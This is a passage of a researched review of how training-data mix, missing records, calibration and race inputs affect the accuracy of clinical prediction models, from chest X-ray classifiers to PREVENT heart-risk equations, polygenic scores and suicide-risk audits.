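
*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) identifies one possible cause, the chest drain, which is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. In both collections, models were more likely to miss a collapsed lung when the image showed no drain, and they did poorly on patients who had a drain but no collapsed lung. The models had partly learned to detect the treatment, so they are least reliable for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. If drains appear more often in one sex's images at a particular hospital, this reliance on drains could also produce a performance gap between men and women that is unrelated to how many of each are in the training data.

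A group can also be fully represented in the training data but rarely appear there as ill. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (2025) tested this with models that look for narrowed leg arteries in photoacoustic tomography images, which are made using laser light and sound. The researchers varied the training data so that the disease was equally common in both sexes, two or five times as common in men, or found only in men. When the disease is more common in men, a model that can tell the sexes apart in the images can treat "female" as a sign of health. The researchers attribute the sex bias they found to this kind of shortcut. The test pool had only 40 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

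### Eleven mixes and four datasets

Alloula and colleagues tried to predict whether a group's share of the training data will matter, which a developer with a limited budget would like to know in advance. They used four datasets: chest X-rays that may show fluid around the lungs, photographs of skin lesions, online comments that may be toxic, and, as a controlled case, red or green handwritten digits that the model had to classify as odd or even.

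For each dataset, the researchers first trained a model on a random sample. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on eleven new mixes of data in which the chosen group supplied from 0% to 100% of the records, in steps of 10 percentage points. At first they adjusted only the model's last layer. They repeated the process for many ways of dividing people or images into two groups, such as by age, sex, ethnicity, camera angle or source, with nine runs each.

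Each result is summarized by the slope of a straight line fitted to the group's accuracy at the eleven mixes. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means that accuracy rises by about 14 percentage points as the group's share of the data goes from 0 to 100%. Changing the age mix of the chest X-rays had no effect, and the model did as well on older patients when the fine-tuning data included none of them. For the skin photographs, the model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it had been trained on none from that source.

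Alloula and colleagues found that none of three usual explanations consistently predicted how much a group would gain from a larger share of the training data. They checked whether the group had been scarce in the first round of training, whether the starting model had performed poorly on it, and whether its members were ill unusually often or rarely. X-rays of patients with support devices, for example, made up less than 20% of the first round, yet adding more of them in the second did not reduce the model's error for that group.

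#### The latent separation hypothesis

The latent separation hypothesis is that a group's share of the training data matters to the extent that the model's representations keep the group apart from everyone else. A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, called the image's latent representation, and its last layer makes a prediction from that list. If older patients with fluid around the lungs produce much the same lists as younger patients with it, a rule that the last layer learns from the younger patients will also work for the older ones. But if images from one clinic produce lists unlike any others, the last layer can learn what to do with them only from that clinic's images.

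Separation is measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall inside any one set of possible lists. It is 0 when the groups are indistinguishable and 1 when they do not overlap. Alloula and colleagues compare the groups separately among sick people and among healthy people, so a difference in how common the disease is does not count as separation.

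They prove a theorem about two models that share the same representation but whose last layers come from different training mixes. If the separation is at most ε, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

where both changes ignore the sign. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy differs by 1 percentage point between the models, accuracy for either group can differ by at most 5 points. The reasoning is short. Low separation means that a model's success rate among the sick members of a group is within ε of its success rate among all sick people, and the same goes for the healthy. This is true of both models, so ε enters twice.

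If accuracy means the share of correct answers, the theorem also requires the disease to be equally common in both groups. In a population where half the people are ill, a model that flags everybody and a model that flags nobody are both right half the time. In a group where 90% are ill, the first is right 90% of the time and the second 10%, even if the models cannot tell the groups apart. The experiments avoid this problem by using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

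The theorem only sets an upper limit on how much the mix can change accuracy, so it guarantees a small effect when separation is low but does not prove that the effect will be large when separation is high. The limit can also be far above the actual change. In the digits test, the measured separation between red and green digits was about 0.08, hardly more than between two random halves of the data. The limit at that value is a change of 16 or 17 points, but accuracy barely changed.

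The case for the full hypothesis therefore rests on experiments. Separation and slope were closely correlated across the real datasets. They were also correlated when the researchers retrained the whole network or started from scratch, with coefficients between 0.33 and 0.93, and the effects in these runs were up to ten times as steep. In the main experiments, the starting model had already been trained on some data from every group, and "zero percent" meant only that the second round of training included none from the group. The main experiments therefore probably understated how much the mix would matter for a model that had never been trained on that group.

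The evidence that separation causes the sensitivity is much weaker. When the researchers penalized separation during training, separation fell by about 13% and the accuracy slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00. The slope changed in the expected direction, but it was already so close to zero that it could not fall much.

They also tested the idea on two large radiology models that other teams had trained on more than a million images each. In both, groups defined by how the image was taken were the most separated, followed by those defined by age, ethnicity and gender. Balancing the fine-tuning data by camera view or procedure raised accuracy for the affected groups by 2 or 3 percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

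Race and poverty still matter when collecting X-rays. Alloula and colleagues warn against using their results to justify spending less on data from marginalized groups, and they point out that their categories are coarse. Changing the balance of white and non-white patients in the training data can have little effect on a model that still fails a small community within the non-white group. The way an image is taken may also depend on who the patient is. If people in a poor district mostly attend one hospital with an old scanner, an imbalance between scanners is also an imbalance between communities.

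### Taking records away and putting them back

The experiments described so far change how many people from a group are in the data. Poorer access to care also leaves gaps in the records of people who are included. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Emily Getzen and Qi Long described a 2023 study in which they deleted parts of real health records to mimic different levels of access. Predictions became worse for patients with less access, and they worsened more for Black patients than for white patients. Models that predicted high blood pressure and diabetes showed strong disparities.

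Getzen and Long deleted related entries from the records together. Someone who never sees a doctor about diabetes will have neither the diagnosis nor the insulin prescription on file. Random deletion will often remove the diagnosis but leave the prescription, from which a model can easily infer the diagnosis. They argue that simpler methods therefore underestimate the harm.

Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, did the reverse and filled gaps in. They studied a version of TriageGO, a tool that helps emergency departments decide who can safely wait. One of its inputs is the problem list, the part of the record where clinicians note a patient's conditions. At Johns Hopkins Hospital the list was empty on arrival in about 36% of visits, for Black and white patients alike. The researchers trained the model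 on the lists as they stood on arrival. They then tested it twice on the same visits, once with those lists and once with the fuller lists that existed when the patient left. These are the results for predicting admission to hospital:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, list on arrival | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| AUC, list at the end | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Admissions missed, list on arrival | 42% | 39% |
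| Admissions missed, list at the end | 27% | 23% |
| False positives, list on arrival | 20% | 26% |
| False positives, list at the end | 23% | 32% |

Fuller lists improved the model about equally for Black and white patients, so missing entries do not seem to explain much of the racial difference in its performance. But the experiment could add only what clinicians wrote down during the visit, so it could not fill in missing entries for patients who left before anyone saw them. Black patients did so more often than white patients (15.1% compared with 12.6%). By the end of the visit, 24% of Black patients' lists were still blank, compared with 20% of white patients' lists.

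The improvement is probably too large. Patients who are admitted stay longer and have more tests, so their lists have more chance to grow, and a long final list partly reflects the admission that the model is supposed to predict. Teeple and colleagues acknowledge that some conditions began during the visit. Their results held when they left out new entries for sepsis and acute kidney injury, the two important conditions most likely to begin then, but this check does not account for diagnoses that staff found only because the patient had been admitted.

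*Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compares 134,513 participants in the American research program All of Us without altering any records. Participants with better access to care had more reliable electronic records and better predictions. People with poor access also differ in other ways, so the deletion experiments are useful even though their gaps are artificial.

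Developers usually fill gaps in the data with estimated values, a practice called imputation. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* compared several methods, using simulations and American intensive-care records, and found that none was consistently best for marginalized groups. A method that helped a group in one setting could harm it in another. Developers therefore have to test the methods on each group rather than choose one on principle.

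### Repairs during training

Collecting new records is slow and expensive, so many researchers have tried to improve results for small groups using the data they already have. The simplest method is reweighting. If a group makes up 10% of patients but 2% of the records, each of its records counts five times. Rolf and colleagues found that reweighting and training for the worst-served group can both help when a group is badly under-represented. Neither helped as much as having a suitable mix of records, and the benefit shrank as the mix improved.

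The broadest test on health records is from 2021. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, used records of 212,140 patients from Stanford's hospitals to predict death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, and readmission within 30 days. They also predicted deaths in two sets of intensive-care records. They compared ordinary training on everyone's data with four alternatives:

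- a separate model for each group
- balanced sampling, which shows the model equal numbers from every group
- choosing, from many candidate models, the one that did best for its worst-served group
- five versions of distributionally robust optimization, here adapted to give extra weight to whole groups with poor results

With few exceptions, no alternative did better than ordinary training for any group. In the intensive-care data, ordinary training was best for every group examined. In the Stanford data, choosing the model by the worst-served group's AUC slightly raised overall AUC but made calibration worse. Robust optimization across age groups reduced AUC, mainly for younger patients.

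One of the exceptions was the Stanford model's prediction of deaths. Its average calibration error for Black patients was 0.65 percentage points, which is large when only 2% of them died. Balanced sampling cut the error by about half.

Small improvements could also have gone unnoticed. The Stanford data included 8,189 Black patients, and the researchers kept a quarter of all patients for testing. At a death rate of 2%, about 40 Black patients in the test set would have died. The 95% confidence interval for the model's AUC on Black patients ran from 0.77 to 0.87, so the test could have missed a gain of 0.02 or 0.03. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their smaller groups, and add that the methods might do better with smaller datasets or more extreme imbalance.

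#### Why another study found large gains

Afrose and colleagues reached a far more hopeful conclusion in 2022, in a study that partly used the same intensive-care records and outcome. Their method, double prioritized bias correction, takes one group at a time and duplicates the records of members who had the rarer outcome, such as Black patients who died. They added up to 19 rounds of copies, trained a model after each, and used the best model for that group only. Sensitivity for deaths in hospital rose by between 6% and 38% in the under-represented groups they tested.

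For five-year survival after breast cancer, the model built for Asian patients found 78% of the deaths among them, compared with 62% for the original model. Models built for Black or Hispanic patients found only 55% and 58% of the deaths among Asian patients, so matching the model to the patient group seemed to matter. It mattered less in the intensive-care data, where the model built for Black patients also had the highest sensitivity for Hispanic and Asian patients.

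Much of the gain may come from a change in who crosses the threshold. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 1,000 patients in a group, 100 of whom die, so it gives each a risk of 10%. If developers copy the deaths so that each appears five times, the training data has 500 deaths among 1,400 records, and the predicted risk becomes 36%. With a threshold of 20%, the original model flags nobody and the new one flags everybody. Sensitivity rises from 0% to 100%, but the new model produces 900 false positives and is no better at distinguishing patients who will die from those who will survive.

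Some of the study's results fit this explanation. Giving extra weight to deaths in every group had almost no effect on the Asian patients or those in their forties, as expected if all the scores rose together and the researchers then reset the common threshold. Giving extra weight only to deaths among Asian patients raised sensitivity from 62% to 80%. Race codes became the fifth and sixth most influential inputs in that model, which could have used them to raise the scores of Asian patients as a group.

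Afrose and colleagues tested separate thresholds for each group without copying training examples and concluded that this was not enough. But they chose those thresholds by a score that penalizes false alarms heavily, so the test did not allow for the same increase in flagging. They also report that balanced accuracy improved for most groups, but changing the threshold alone can produce that improvement when a model starts with low sensitivity and high specificity, as this one did.

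Pfohl and colleagues judged their models by AUC, calibration and average error, none of which improves just because a model flags more people, so the two sets of results are compatible. Copying can be worthwhile if a missed death is much worse than a false alarm, but a hospital could get a similar effect by openly setting a lower threshold for the group, and it would then know how it was trading false alarms against missed deaths. For patients under 30, the extra false alarms in the breast-cancer or intensive-care models can outweigh the cases gained, and Afrose and colleagues found that balanced accuracy fell in that age group.

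#### Newer attempts

Some recent work adds synthetic patients to the training data. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) trained X-ray models on synthetic images, then on real ones. It measured how often each model labeled a sick person's X-ray as clear, in groups defined by combinations of traits such as sex and ethnicity. The gap in this rate between the worst-served and best-served groups shrank by 19.3% on average, leaving about four fifths of it, and AUC rose by 6.5%. In one dataset the gap fell from 26 percentage points to 21. This is a better result than most methods in the 2021 comparison achieved, because AUC improved along with fairness.

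Another option is to add race as an input. The examples in the previous section suggested that this can help when groups differ in risk, but it could backfire when the label records what doctors did rather than how ill the patient was. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* warns that marginalized patients may have received different care for similar symptoms, and that models can learn and perpetuate this. Doctors decide whom to admit from an emergency department. If they have admitted Black patients less often than other patients with the same symptoms, a model that knows a patient's race could learn to do the same.

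### From accuracy to patients

Researchers control the mix of groups in the training data in these experiments, so they can tell what caused a change in accuracy. They could not do this by comparing two finished models from different hospitals. However, the experiments measure the effect of replacing one group's records with another's, whereas a hospital that recruits more women normally keeps its records of men. Alloula and colleagues leave the effect of adding records without removing others to future work.

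The extra records also come from the same collection as the rest, so people who never reached that hospital are missing from every training mix and from the test data. If the labels are wrong more often for one group, the test data has the same errors, and the experiment may show no gap where there is one.

Even when a change in accuracy is reliable, it is hard to tell how much harm it would cause. A 10-point fall in balanced accuracy for skin photographs could come from a 20-point fall in sensitivity, which would mean many missed cancers, or from a 20-point fall in specificity, which would mean many people having harmless moles removed. No doctor saw the predictions in any of these experiments. A dermatologist might have caught the cancers that the model missed, or might have trusted the model and sent the patients home.

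## Heart-disease and genetic risk scores applied outside the populations they came from

The experiments in the last section tested each model on patients from the same collection as its training data. Doctors use scores on people from elsewhere, so researchers also run external validations. They apply a finished score, unchanged, to the old records of people whose data were not used to build it, then compare the events it predicted over the following years with those that happened.

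The simplest summary is the observed-to-expected ratio. Suppose a score predicts an average risk of 6% for 1,000 people, which gives 60 expected heart attacks or strokes. If 75 occur, the ratio is 1.25 and the score underestimated risk. A ratio below 1 means it overestimated risk.

Average predicted risk can match the average observed rate even when a score underestimates risk for high scorers and overestimates it for low scorers. Many researchers therefore also sort people into ten bands by predicted risk, plot the observed rates against the predicted ones, and fit a line. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope above 1 means that observed risk rises faster than predicted risk, usually because the score underestimates risk for high scorers. Researchers measure how well the score ranks people separately, using the C-index, a version of AUC for outcomes that take years to appear.

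### From one town to three million records

The first widely used heart-risk score came from the Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948 with about 5,200 residents of a town in Massachusetts, nearly all of them white. The score used age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure and its treatment, smoking and diabetes. When D'Agostino and colleagues tested it on six other American cohorts in 2001, it predicted risk reasonably well for white and Black adults but overestimated it for Japanese American and Hispanic men and for Native American women. Brindle and colleagues reported in 2005 that in the west of Scotland the score underestimated deaths from heart disease and stroke, by a larger margin in deprived areas.

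The Pooled Cohort Equations replaced it in American guidelines in 2013. According to *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations*, they are based on data from 24,626 people, of whom 20,338 were white and 4,288 African American. The equations have separate versions for Black and white patients. Everyone else gets the white version, so a Korean or Mexican woman gets the same score as a white woman with the same measurements.

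Their main fault was overestimation. Among 559,241 adults followed for about ten years, the equations predicted between 1.80 and 2.18 times as many heart attacks and strokes as occurred, depending on the group, an observed-to-expected ratio of roughly 0.5. Mathew, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT risk score*, found a slope of 0.51 in 2.5 million American veterans. The low-scoring South Asian patients described earlier are an exception.

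In *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024) used 25 datasets covering 3,281,919 people. Of these, 13% were Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian, according to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*. In the second sample, which the developers used to check the equations, 9% were Black. The developers dropped race as an input, added kidney function, and made three other inputs optional: hemoglobin A1c (a measure of blood sugar), protein in the urine, and the deprivation of the patient's zip code. Follow-up averaged 4.8 years, which is short for a ten-year prediction.

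### The newest tests of PREVENT

The most detailed test by ethnic group is from Southern California. In *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 542,848 members of the Kaiser Permanente health system for up to ten years. The outcome was any heart attack, stroke, fatal coronary disease or heart failure. The paper reports predicted risk divided by observed risk. The table shows the inverse, so values above 1 mean the equations underestimated risk.

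| Group | People | Observed/expected, basic equation | Observed/expected, with optional inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 1.19 | 1.59 |
| Pacific Islander and Native Hawaiian | 7,716 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Asian, all | 110,855 | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Korean | 5,843 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| Japanese | 5,226 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Vietnamese | 8,524 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| South Asian | 9,793 | 0.93 | 1.19 |
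| Filipino | 35,490 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Other Southeast Asian | 5,197 | 0.96 | 1.20 |

In the table, PREVENT underestimates risk most for White patients, who supplied about four fifths of its data. Having many records from a group evidently does not guarantee good calibration for that group in a new place. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, because smoking status was missing for about 30% of people and the researchers counted them all as non-smokers, which lowers the predictions.

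American statistics have often put Asian people and Pacific Islanders in one category. If Au and colleagues had done so, the ratio would have been roughly 0.87, because there were 14 times as many Asian patients as Pacific Islanders. That apparent overestimate would have hidden the underestimate for Pacific Islanders. The "Asian" category also combines groups for which the equation performs differently. With the optional inputs, its predictions are about right for Chinese patients and too low for South Asian patients. Those inputs were often unavailable, as more than 70% of the Asian patients had no recent hemoglobin A1c or urine result.

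Yan and colleagues had too few Pacific Islander patients to report as a group, but they did include Black and Hispanic patients. For the score that covers only heart attack and stroke, which is used to decide who gets a statin, the slopes were 1.21 for Black patients, 1.08 for white, 1.03 for Hispanic, 1.01 for Asian Indian and 0.77 for Chinese patients.

Neuen, Major and colleagues (2026), in *Multinational validation of the PREVENT and SCORE2 cardiovascular risk equations*, tested PREVENT on 6.4 million people in 44 cohorts and 18 drug trials, and found generally good average performance in North America, Europe and Asia. But regional averages, like the category "Asian", can hide differences between populations. *Drivers of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease in South Asians* reports that nobody has prospectively validated any risk calculator for people living in South Asia.

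#### Poverty, missing tests and disagreement over one hospital system

The evidence on deprived patients comes largely from Duke University's hospitals and clinics in North Carolina. Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice*, compared 127,151 patients who had complete records with a larger set of 406,230 that included people with missing tests. They replaced each missing value with the median for the patient's race and sex. PREVENT ranked patients about equally well in both sets but underestimated risk more in the larger one.

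Hong and colleagues conclude that PREVENT generalizes well. A conference abstract by several of the same Duke researchers, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk*, found the equations fair across demographic and social groups. But in *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations*, Harris, Bilker and Hennessy (2026) find that Hong and colleagues' results show substantial underestimation of risk for Black patients, people on Medicaid and people in the most deprived neighborhoods. The two interpretations of these results can both be true, because Hong and colleagues rely mostly on how well the equations rank patients, while Harris and colleagues rely on calibration. Calibration matters more when a doctor is deciding whether a patient's risk is over 5%.

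Harris and colleagues also argue that the way PREVENT handles other causes of death will make it underestimate heart risk where overdoses and injuries make up an unusual share of deaths. The equations allow for the chance that a patient will die of something else before having a heart attack, but they group cancer, overdose, suicide and injury into one category, in the proportions found among the people in PREVENT's data. Nobody has tested this argument, and the simplest arithmetic suggests that the equations would overestimate the risk, because extra deaths from overdose leave fewer people alive to have heart attacks.

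Their warning about how researchers count events is better supported. Suppose 50 of 100 people die of other causes in the first year, and 10 of the remaining 50 later have a heart attack. The true rate is 10%, but the common Kaplan–Meier method treats the people who died as if they had dropped out of the study, and gives 20%. A correct prediction of 10% would then look too low by half. Real death rates are far lower, so the distortion is smaller, but it is still largest in the groups with the most deaths from other causes.

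Statins also complicate the comparison, because people who start one during the study have fewer heart attacks, which lowers observed risk. ConsultantLive's *Pooled Cohort Equations Outperform PREVENT in Predicting ASCVD Risk Without Statins* describes a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, in which PREVENT underestimated risk in patients who took no statin during follow-up and the older equations were more accurate. Black patients who qualify for statins are less likely to take them, so missing treatment may explain part of the gap between their observed and predicted risk. The low score could still do harm, because a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without it.

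### Who misses a statin and who gets one needlessly

These ratios give a rough estimate of the error at the 5% threshold, where doctors now start a statin. If the slope of 1.21 for Black patients held down to zero, a score of 4.1% would mean a true risk of 5%. Black patients who score between 4.1% and 5% would then get only a discussion, although their true risk meets the guideline's threshold for a prescription. For Chinese and Korean patients in Southern California, the observed-to-expected ratio for heart attack and stroke was 0.67 with the basic equation. They would reach a true risk of 5% only at a score of about 7.5%, so those who score between 5% and 7.5% would start a statin early. They would take on a small risk of muscle problems or diabetes for less benefit than the guideline is based on.

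The switch from the old equations affects many more people than these errors do. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) applied the old and new rules to a national survey of 24,199 adults. If only firm recommendations count, 3.0 million fewer Americans now take or qualify for a statin. The share fell by 4.3 percentage points among Black adults, compared with 1.5 among white, 1.1 among Hispanic and 0.9 among Asian adults. If people with a 30-year risk of 10% or more are also included, 20.8 million more people qualify. The share rose by 6.2 points among Black adults and by 11 to 12.5 points in the other groups.

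Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, found the same pattern among primary care patients in Nashville. Replacing the 7.5% threshold on the old equations with a 3% threshold on PREVENT increased the number of white patients who qualified for statins by 32.7% and reduced the number of Black patients who qualified by 4.7%.

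Losing a statin recommendation is an error only if the person's true risk was above the treatment threshold. The old equations gave Black patients a higher starting risk and also predicted about twice as many events as occurred, so many of those who lost a recommendation probably had less to gain from a statin than their old score implied. Diao and colleagues cannot say how many, because they counted the people who qualify for treatment and did not track who later fell ill. They still worry that the gap in treatment will widen, since Black Americans die of heart disease more often and are already less likely to get statins.

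### The dispute over race as an input

PREVENT's developers deliberately left race out. Khan, who led the work, acknowledged in Northwestern University's *New Tool Predicts Cardiovascular Disease Risk More Accurately* (2025) that this had raised concerns about underestimating risk for people who face racism. Britain's QRISK calculator, by contrast, has included self-reported ethnicity since 2008, as well as neighborhood deprivation since 2007.

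People who want to keep race in predictive models argue that patients with the same risk should get the same treatment. *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations from a panel of 14 experts, illustrates this with data on 1.1 million Americans who had raised blood sugar. Black patients were about 35% more likely than white patients to develop diabetes. If a clinic offered a lifestyle program to the quarter of patients at highest predicted risk, Black patients would get 51% of the places with race in the model but 31% without it, as white patients at lower risk got places instead. Something unmeasured is making Black patients ill more often, and on this view a model that omits race fails to account for it. People can hold this view and still believe that race is a social category,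 since a prediction needs only a stable association, not a biological cause.

One objection to including race in a risk score is that everyone who ticks the same box gets the same adjustment, whether they grew up in Lagos or Mississippi. The categories are also unreliable. Were, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* that definitions differ between countries, that the US government recently added a Middle Eastern or North African category, and that administrative records of race are less accurate for patients who are not white. A doctor who sees a coefficient for Black patients may also assume it reflects a biological difference and stop looking for the cause.

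Race terms in clinical formulas have also directed care away from Black and Hispanic patients. The kidney-function equation that American laboratories adopted from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. Patients can start accruing waiting time for a transplant once their kidney function falls to 20. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 got a 20.9 and had to wait until the disease was worse. Were and colleagues describe a calculator that estimated the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a cesarean and gave lower figures for Black and Hispanic women. The lower figures discouraged these women from trying, so more of them would have another cesarean, whatever their real chances.

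The two sides mostly draw on different kinds of decision. In the diabetes example, including race raises a Black patient's score, and a high score brings help. In the kidney equation, including race made the patient look healthier. Ladin and colleagues separate decisions such as a biopsy or a statin, where an error in either direction hurts the patient, from rationing, where everyone would like a high score. They would allow race in the first kind if it clearly improves accuracy beyond what other available facts can achieve. For rationing, they also want a judgement about fairness, because an accurate score can still distribute resources in a way that people find unjust. Neither rule helps if the label is biased, as hospital admissions may be.

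The heart equations are a poor test of what happens when developers remove race, because the data, the other inputs and the method all changed at the same time. They do show that removing race need not make predictions worse. In the study of 559,241 adults, PREVENT ranked Black patients by risk more accurately than the old equations did and was far better calibrated overall. It is also unclear whether putting race back would fix the remaining underestimate. Harris and colleagues found that adding race, social circumstances and the interactions between them made no material difference at Duke. Zip-code deprivation is only a partial substitute for race. In Nashville, including it lowered the scores of patients who were not Black and barely changed those of Black patients.

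This fits the earlier finding of Coots and colleagues that race matters mainly when treatment is rationed. Statins are cheap and not rationed, so the case for including race in the model currently looks weak. Developers who remove race should still publish the model's calibration for each group afterward. Ladin and colleagues say this has not always happened.

The 2026 guideline also keeps ancestry in the decision. Epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) lists "higher-risk ancestry" among the factors a doctor should weigh when a patient scores between 3% and 5%. A doctor can therefore take account of a patient's South Asian ancestry, for example, but the size of the adjustment now depends on the doctor. This helps less when a patient's score is wrongly below 3%.

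### Genetic scores

Polygenic scores have a more severe version of the same problem. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many places in the genome where people's DNA commonly differs:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here x is the number of copies of a variant a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and β is that variant's weight. Researchers estimate the weights by testing each variant separately for a link with the disease in very large groups of people. Martin and colleagues calculated in 2019 that about 79% of the participants in such studies had European ancestry, compared with 16% of the world's population.

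Most variants in a genetic risk score are markers that people tend to inherit along with a nearby variant that causes disease. This is one reason the score's weights work less well outside the population they were estimated in. If the correlation between marker and cause is 0.9 in Europeans and 0.4 in another population, the marker captures the square of that, or 81% of the causal variant's effect on differences between people in the first group and 16% in the second. These correlations weaken as populations diverge, and they generally extend over shorter stretches of DNA in African populations.

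A variant's contribution to the variation in a trait also depends on its frequency. A variant with frequency p and effect size β contributes 2p(1 − p)β². If 30% of chromosomes carry it in Europe and 2% elsewhere, its contribution elsewhere is less than a tenth as large, even if its effect size is the same. Variants that are rare in Europe and common elsewhere are likely to be missing from the score.

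Privé and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy in 2022, using scores for 245 traits built from British volunteers' data and tested on other people in the same project. On average, the scores explained about 65% as much of the variation in people of Indian ancestry as in people of northwestern European ancestry, 49% as much in people of Chinese ancestry and 18% as much in people of Nigerian ancestry. All of them lived in Britain, so differences between health systems cannot explain much of the gap.

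Accuracy declines gradually with genetic distance, both within and across the usual ancestry categories. Ding and colleagues (2023) ranked patients in Los Angeles by their genetic distance from the British volunteers whose data were used to build a set of genetic scores. Among patients of European ancestry, the scores were 14% less accurate for the most distant tenth than for the nearest. They were about as accurate for the nearest tenth of Hispanic patients as for the most distant tenth of patients of European ancestry.

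A genetic risk score's average can also differ between populations for reasons unrelated to disease. If a clinic flags anyone who scores above the cutoff for the top 5% of Europeans, and another group's average is 0.8 standard deviations higher, it will flag about 20% of that group. Clinics can correct for this by comparing patients with others of similar ancestry, but the correction does not restore the accuracy the score loses outside the population it was developed in.

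More diverse samples improve genetic risk scores. In 2021 Graham and colleagues combined cholesterol data from 1.65 million people, about 350,000 of them of non-European ancestry. They found that adding people from other populations made scores transfer better across populations than adding more Europeans did, as one would expect from the formula of Rolf and colleagues. A 2023 score for coronary disease by Patel and colleagues, built from studies of several ancestries, outperformed earlier scores in African, European, Hispanic and South Asian participants, but it still performed worst in people of African ancestry.

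A large sample alone does not close the gap. In 2022, Yengo and colleagues studied height in 5.4 million people and found variants that explained about 40% of the variation in people of European ancestry, but only 10% to 20% in people of other ancestries.

In heart disease, doctors would most likely use a polygenic score when a patient's ordinary risk score doesn't settle whether to start a statin. The polygenic score would identify some people with an ordinary score of 4% who should start one, but it would miss more of them where it is less accurate. Those it missed would have the same discussion with their doctor as they would have had without it.

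## Subgroup audits of models built on medical records and images

In a subgroup audit, researchers run a model on one set of patients, usually held-out records from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and compare its errors between groups. Audits take little effort because the records already exist. But their results are easy to misread, because a model with nothing wrong with it can still have different error rates for different groups.

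### Suicide after a mental health visit

In 2021, Yates Coley and colleagues tested two models that predict whether a patient will die by suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit. They used nearly 14 million visits by 1.4 million patients at seven American health systems between 2009 and 2017, with half the patients for training and half for testing. The table shows how the simpler model, a logistic regression, performed when it flagged the 10% of visits with the highest scores.

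| | White | Black | Race not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in the test data | 4,031,135 | 578,508 | 274,702 |
| Suicides within 90 days, per 10,000 visits | 2.65 | 0.56 | 5.71 |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Sensitivity | 62% | 10% | 28% |

*Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (Psychiatric News, 2021) gives an AUC for Black patients that is not far below the figure for white patients, yet the model's sensitivity for Black patients is only a sixth as high. The model seems to have ranked Black patients fairly well against each other but given most of them low scores, since their recorded suicide rate was about a fifth of the white rate. Few of their visits therefore reached the threshold set for all patients. The 10% sensitivity for Black patients is also uncertain because only 65 of their visits in the dataset preceded a suicide. About 30 of those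 were in the test half, and the model flagged about three. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 23%.

The ranking itself was poor for American Indian and Alaska Native patients (AUC 0.60), though only 21 of their visits preceded a suicide.

Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) lists some possible causes. Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients have more trouble getting mental health care, so their records contain less information about risk. Clinicians are also less likely to diagnose them when they get care. Officials may also record some of their suicides as accidents, which would make the labels in the data wrong. The low recorded rate for Black patients would then be partly false, and the model would have learned it. The true rate has also been changing. According to *Validation of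 a self-harm prediction model in black youth* (2026), suicide deaths among Black people aged 10 to 24 rose from 8.2 to 10.7 per 100,000 between 2018 and 2023, after Coley's data end.

#### Later tests

Suicide attempts are more common than suicide deaths, so audits of models that predict attempts have more cases. Healio's *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023) describes an audit by Papini and colleagues, who used 1.4 million visits in Northern California, 9,093 of which preceded an attempt. AUC was 0.85 overall and varied little between groups. But at a threshold that gave 95% specificity, sensitivity ranged from 28% for American Indian and Alaska Native patients to 48% for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. American Indian and Alaska Native patients also had the highest rate of attempts, at 19.3 per 1,000 visits.

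*Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (Haroz, Rebman and colleagues, 2024) tested published models at a clinic and hospital service for the White Mountain Apache Tribe in the southwestern United States. The researchers expected the models to do badly, but one had an AUC of 0.81 for suicide attempts and 0.86 for suicide deaths, although there were only 37 deaths. That model came from the Mental Health Research Network, the group of health systems behind Coley's study, and American Indian or Alaska Native patients had accounted for only 1.1% of visits in its validation data. A model from Vanderbilt University, whose published validation sample listed no American Indian patients, had an AUC of 0.68 for attempts.

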